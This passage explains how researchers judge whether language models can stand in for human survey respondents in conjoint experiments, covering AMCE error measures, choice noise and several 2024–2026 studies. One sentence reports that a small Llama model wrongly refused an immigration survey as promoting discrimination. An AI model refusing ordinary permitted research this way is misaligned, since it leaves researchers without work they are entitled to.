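|---|---|---|
| Directions of effects | Share of AMCEs with the same sign | Above 0.7 |
| Ranking and relative sizes | Correlation between the two lists of AMCEs | 95% interval entirely above 0.7 |
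| Exact sizes | Root mean squared error (RMSE) | Below 0.05 |
| Exact sizes | Share of the model's AMCEs inside people's 95% intervals | Above 0.7 |
| Interactions and subgroup differences | The same statistics for effects within subgroups | As above |
| Individual choices | F1 score, here close to the share of choices predicted correctly | Above 0.7 |

With M attribute levels, the RMSE is

RMSE = √(Σ (model's AMCE − people's AMCE)² / M)

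An RMSE of 0.05 is a large error, because the median AMCE in a set of 15 highly cited experiments was itself 0.05.

If a model's average marginal component effects (AMCEs) are all exactly twice as large as people's, the signs all agree and the correlation is 1, even though the sizes are all wrong. A model that gives the same answers whether it is asked to imitate a man or a woman could match all the overall AMCEs and still show none of the differences between men and women.

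People don't agree perfectly with each other, so a model's score needs a human benchmark. When Clayton and colleagues reran eight experiments with new respondents, the median correlation between the old and new AMCEs was 0.9. Even if the true effects are identical, only about 83 percent of the AMCEs from a second human sample of the same size will fall inside the first sample's 95 percent intervals. For individual choices, people's consistency averages 77 percent. Under the correction for answering error described earlier, this implies that they misreport about 13 percent of their preferences, so a model that predicted everyone's preferences perfectly would match only about 87 percent of their answers.

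### Heavier weights or steadier choices

Suppose two travellers choose between pairs of hotels that differ only in whether they serve breakfast, which half of them do. Both travellers give breakfast a weight of 1, but their choices contain different amounts of random error. In a conditional logit, a traveller with noise scale s chooses a hotel with breakfast over one without it with probability

e^(1/s) / (e^(1/s) + 1)

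Suppose two travellers value breakfast equally, but the first has a noise scale of 1 and the second has a noise scale of 0.25. If only one of two hotels serves breakfast, the first traveller picks it with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.98. If both hotels serve breakfast or neither does, each traveller picks at random. The AMCE of breakfast is therefore 0.23 for the first traveller and 0.48 for the second. When a model has a larger AMCE than people, it may give the attribute more weight or just choose more consistently.

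An AMCE is a difference between probabilities, so it has the same unit for every model, and a hotel owner can use it to see how much a better rating would help with each assistant. But it also depends on the noise scale, as the example of the two travellers shows, so it can't show which model gives ratings more weight. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* is therefore only partly right to call the AMCE "scale-free" and conclude that researchers can compare it across models and temperatures. The audit's own check on temperature avoids the problem by comparing ratios. The effect of the top rating was −1.07 times that of the highest price at a temperature of 0.7, and −1.06 times at 0.

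Noise usually changes the ratios of AMCEs less than it changes the AMCEs themselves, but it can change the ratios too. The next table is for a chooser who gives one two-level attribute a weight of 1 and another a weight of 0.9.

| Noise scale | AMCE, weight 1 | AMCE, weight 0.9 | Ratio of AMCEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

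When choices contain very little noise, the more heavily weighted of two attributes decides most choices where they conflict, and the lighter one matters mainly when the options tie on the heavier one. The lighter attribute's average marginal component effect (AMCE) then falls even though its weight hasn't changed. A very consistent model can therefore seem to give a secondary attribute much less weight than people do, even when the underlying weights are the same.

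The ratio of the logit weights stays at 0.9 in every row, provided that the logit describes the choices correctly. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) uses such ratios to express models' preferences as willingness to pay, such as how many more Hong Kong dollars a model would pay for a harbour view than for a city view. The models were willing to pay less for a higher floor than people in an earlier study were. They may have given less weight to the floor or more weight to the price, but the ratio doesn't show which.

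If a model differs from people only in choosing more consistently, its logit weights should all be larger than theirs by the same multiple. In the immigration task that Mao and Zhao gave to GPT-3.5, the model's weight was 3.9 times people's for a job contract, 2.5 times for a graduate degree and 1.2 times for an unauthorised entry. More consistent choices alone would not produce such different multiples.

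Repeated tasks measure part of the noise directly. Suppose people give the same answer to a repeated task 77 percent of the time and a model does so 95 percent of the time. An AMCE of 0.10 for people and one of 0.13 for the model both become about 0.14 after correction, so the apparent difference disappears. However, as described earlier, the correction treats wavering between similar options as error.

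Repeating a task also doesn't reveal arbitrary reactions that are the same every time. In the hotel audit, most of the retested models never changed their answer to a repeated task, yet the hotels' invented names still influenced the choices. A researcher can uncover some of these reactions by changing the names, wording and order between repetitions while keeping the attributes fixed.

Noise also complicates comparisons between groups of people. Clayton and colleagues found that younger, male and non-white respondents often answered less consistently than others. When they corrected 1,870 differences between subgroups' AMCEs for this noise, 82 percent grew, 12 percent shrank and 5 percent changed sign. In the immigration experiment, men and women seemed to differ by 4 percentage points in how they treated immigrants who had once entered without authorisation. After the correction, the difference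 was half a point and no longer distinguishable from zero. If a model fails to reproduce a subgroup difference, that difference may be an artefact of noise in the human data.

### Six published experiments with simulated respondents

Hung and colleagues tested whether models could stand in for the respondents in six political science studies. The studies included 13 experimental setups and covered immigration, climate migration, climate agreements, housing, candidates' gender and women in politics. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Llama, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters.

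For each original respondent, the researchers created a simulated one with the same demographics, such as a 35-year-old college-educated centrist man from California. They then showed the model the profiles that the original respondent had seen and asked it to answer as that person would. They stressed in the prompt that the model was simulating a human decision and must not refuse, partly because the smaller Llama had wrongly treated the immigration survey as an attempt to promote discrimination. In every setup, at least 97 percent of the answers contained a usable choice.

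The researchers tested whether models and people chose similar profiles, whether their choices led to similar estimates, and whether the estimates stayed the same when the model or temperature changed.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| How often each attribute level appears among chosen profiles | Every model passed in all 13 setups |
| Whole profiles chosen | Models differed from people in 121 of 165 runs |
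| Individual choices | No model passed in any setup with the necessary data |
| Signs of AMCEs | Agreement mostly above or near 0.7 |
| Correlation of AMCEs | High for immigration and climate agreements, often low for candidates' gender |
| Sizes of AMCEs | RMSE often above 0.05; rarely more than 70% inside people's intervals |
| Stability across models | Many estimates varied more than sampling error would explain |

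The perfect result in the first row means little, because the test is very easy to pass. It uses the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if two sets of shares are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. A model passes if the distance is reliably below 0.3. Suppose 60 percent of the applicants that people choose have a degree, compared with 40 percent of those the model chooses. The distance is only 0.14, even though people and the model have opposite preferences.

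A model's shares also had to correlate with people's. But each gender makes up about half of all chosen immigrants, and each of the ten countries about a tenth, almost regardless of anyone's preferences, so even the shares of a model that chose at random would correlate highly with people's.

Comparing whole profiles is more demanding. The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much the attributes of the profiles people chose would have to change to match those of the profiles the model chose. To find out how large this distance would be by chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled respondents between the human and simulated groups. The 44 runs without a clear difference are weak evidence of agreement. In the experiment on candidates' gender, for example, nearly every chosen profile was unique, so the test had little power, and all the models passed at the main temperature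 setting of 0.5. In the experiment on climate agreements, which had 34,000 choices across about 2,800 profiles, every model failed.

In that experiment, the models got most of the signs right, but the sizes were often far off. Some of the gap could come from people's answering errors, which Hung and colleagues did not correct for. Respondents in Clayton and colleagues' rerun of the experiment gave the same answer to a repeated task 78 percent of the time, so people's true effects would be about a third larger than the estimates. A model that reproduced the true preferences without error would then have AMCEs about a third larger than people's estimated AMCEs. This would produce a gap of 0.05 only where people's estimated AMCEs were about 0.15 or more, so answering errors are unlikely to account for large errors in small effects.

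The share of a model's AMCEs that fall inside people's confidence intervals is more sensitive to such errors. With 34,000 choices, the 95 percent interval for an attribute with four levels extends about 0.01 to either side of the estimate. If people's AMCE is 0.05, a model's AMCE that is a third larger falls outside the interval. The same AMCE might fall inside in a smaller experiment, where the intervals are wider.

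Models matched people less well on effects within subgroups than on overall effects. Some correlations were negative, so the attributes that mattered more to a group of people tended to matter less to the simulated group. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) found a possible reason by studying how GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered as assigned personas. People's answers varied along nearly ten effective dimensions, or roughly independent patterns, while the models' answers varied along only about five. The models seemed to apply a simple rule to a few facts about the person.

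The failure to predict individual choices is less surprising. The models were given only a few demographic facts about each person, and people with the same age, education and politics can want different things. The threshold of 0.7 ignores how well anyone could predict a choice from these facts. Task difficulty also matters. In Davidson's study of content moderation, the models matched people's choices far more often when two posts clearly differed than when they contained the same slur. A better benchmark would be how well one person's choices predict those of another with the same demographic profile.

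To measure stability, Hung and colleagues calculated

R = τ / SE

where τ is the standard deviation of an effect between settings, beyond what sampling error explains, and SE is the typical standard error. A value above 1 means that the choice of setting matters more than ordinary sampling error. Many effects exceeded 1 when the researchers compared models, and no model was best throughout. A researcher who tried several models and reported the one closest to people would therefore make simulated respondents look more reliable than they are.

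The researchers deliberately chose cheap models and dropped Gemini 2.5 Pro from their plan, partly because of the cost of its reasoning. Their results therefore cover models affordable on an ordinary research budget, and today's best models are much more capable than those they tested. More capable models may imitate people better, but if they also answer more consistently, their AMCEs could be further from people's.

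The models may also have learned the results of these experiments in training. Agreement was particularly good for the immigration experiment, which is famous, although even there no model's RMSE fell below 0.05. Hung and colleagues therefore regard the agreement they found as an upper bound. That is reasonable for the same models in unpublished experiments, but better models could exceed it. The researchers suggest running simulated respondents alongside a new experiment, before the human results are published.

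They conclude that the evidence required depends on the claim. Simulated respondents may help researchers test a design before they pay for a survey, but weights with the same signs as people's don't justify using simulated respondents to estimate how large an effect is.

### Agents built from reviews

Years of posts about computer monitors may reveal much more about someone's taste in them than demographic facts do. For *Your Reviews Replicate You*, Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026) collected up to 1,000 posts and comments from each of 200 active users of a Reddit forum on monitors. They built an agent for each user with GPT-5.1 and a search system that retrieved relevant posts whenever the agent had to make a choice.

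To validate the agents, Xuan and colleagues found 163 reviews in which a user had compared two levels of an attribute, such as two kinds of panel, and said which was better. The agent had to predict the preference from the user's earlier posts. They report 87.73 percent accuracy, or 143 correct answers, but they also report 149 correct answers, which would be 91 percent.

Both figures are well above the 50 percent expected from random guessing. A harder test would compare the agents with a rule of always guessing the level most users prefer. If nine out of ten reviewers liked the same panel, that rule would do as well as the agents without using any information about individuals. The researchers describe an agent that correctly predicted an unusual preference for a lower resolution, but a few examples don't show how often agents made such predictions correctly.

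Each agent then completed a conjoint experiment with 16 pairs of monitors. Panel type and resolution had the largest effects, together accounting for 62 percent of the total importance of the five attributes. The real users never completed these tasks, which Xuan and colleagues call the study's most fundamental limitation. The validation tested one attribute at a time, but a conjoint experiment is meant to measure trade-offs. An agent may correctly predict that its user prefers one panel and a high refresh rate without predicting which of the two the user would give up. The 163 reviews also came from only 85 of the 200 users, and those 85 may have expressed their tastes more clearly than the rest.

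### Small human samples extended by models

Another approach keeps some human respondents and uses their answers to correct a model's. *Large Language Models for Market Research* (Wang, 2024) describes a statistical method for combining the two kinds of data in conjoint analysis. Its estimates approach the correct values as the amount of data grows, whereas replacing people's answers with a model's can increase bias.

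Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Economic Modeling*, built on this method at Amazon. In their conjoint experiment, customers chose between four online stores with different delivery options and one physical store. For one test product, the researchers used the choices of 10 percent of the customers to learn how a customer's choice depends on the options and on the model's answer to the same task. They used this relationship to predict the other customers' choices, then estimated the weights from the predictions. They compared these weights with the ones estimated from all the real choices.

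The table shows how the average percentage error in the weights changed, compared with using the 10 percent human sample alone.

| Data used to estimate the weights | Change in error (points) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's raw answers | +0.1 |
| Human sample plus Claude's raw answers | −8.4 |
| Corrected answers from a small model tuned on other products | −16.5 |
| Corrected answers from Claude | −16.6 |

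Correction reduced the error considerably, and tuning a model on choices about other products gave no further advantage. But the correction model used the features of the delivery options as well as the language model's answers. The comparison doesn't include a version that used the features alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the language model. The results also cover only one product.

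The raw answers matched individual customers' choices 42.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing among five stores. Adding basic facts about the customer, such as age and education, barely changed the rate (42.4 percent), while adding seven of the customer's own earlier choices raised it to 52.4 percent. This fits Hung and colleagues' results, in which demographic profiles failed to predict individual choices, and suggests that a few past decisions predict a person's choices better than a description of the person does.

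Zhang and colleagues also tested their approach on a field experiment in which real customers in some regions of the United States saw new features on the faster delivery options. The features reduced the share of same-day deliveries by 0.60 percentage points (±0.08). Zhang and colleagues simulated orders by customers with different personas and used real results from a tenth of the regions to learn how much weight to give each simulated order. For the remaining regions, they predicted a reduction of 0.65 points (±0.10), close to the actual 0.60 (±0.09).

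An alternative correction, trained on the same regions, predicted only 0.39 points (±0.09). The intervals reflect the small amount of human data but not the possibility that the correction model is wrong, so they don't cover the difference between the two methods. The researchers could tell which prediction was better because they had the real results for the other regions. A company that ran the experiment in only a tenth of the regions would have had a human estimate of 0.57 points (±0.27), which is consistent with both predictions.
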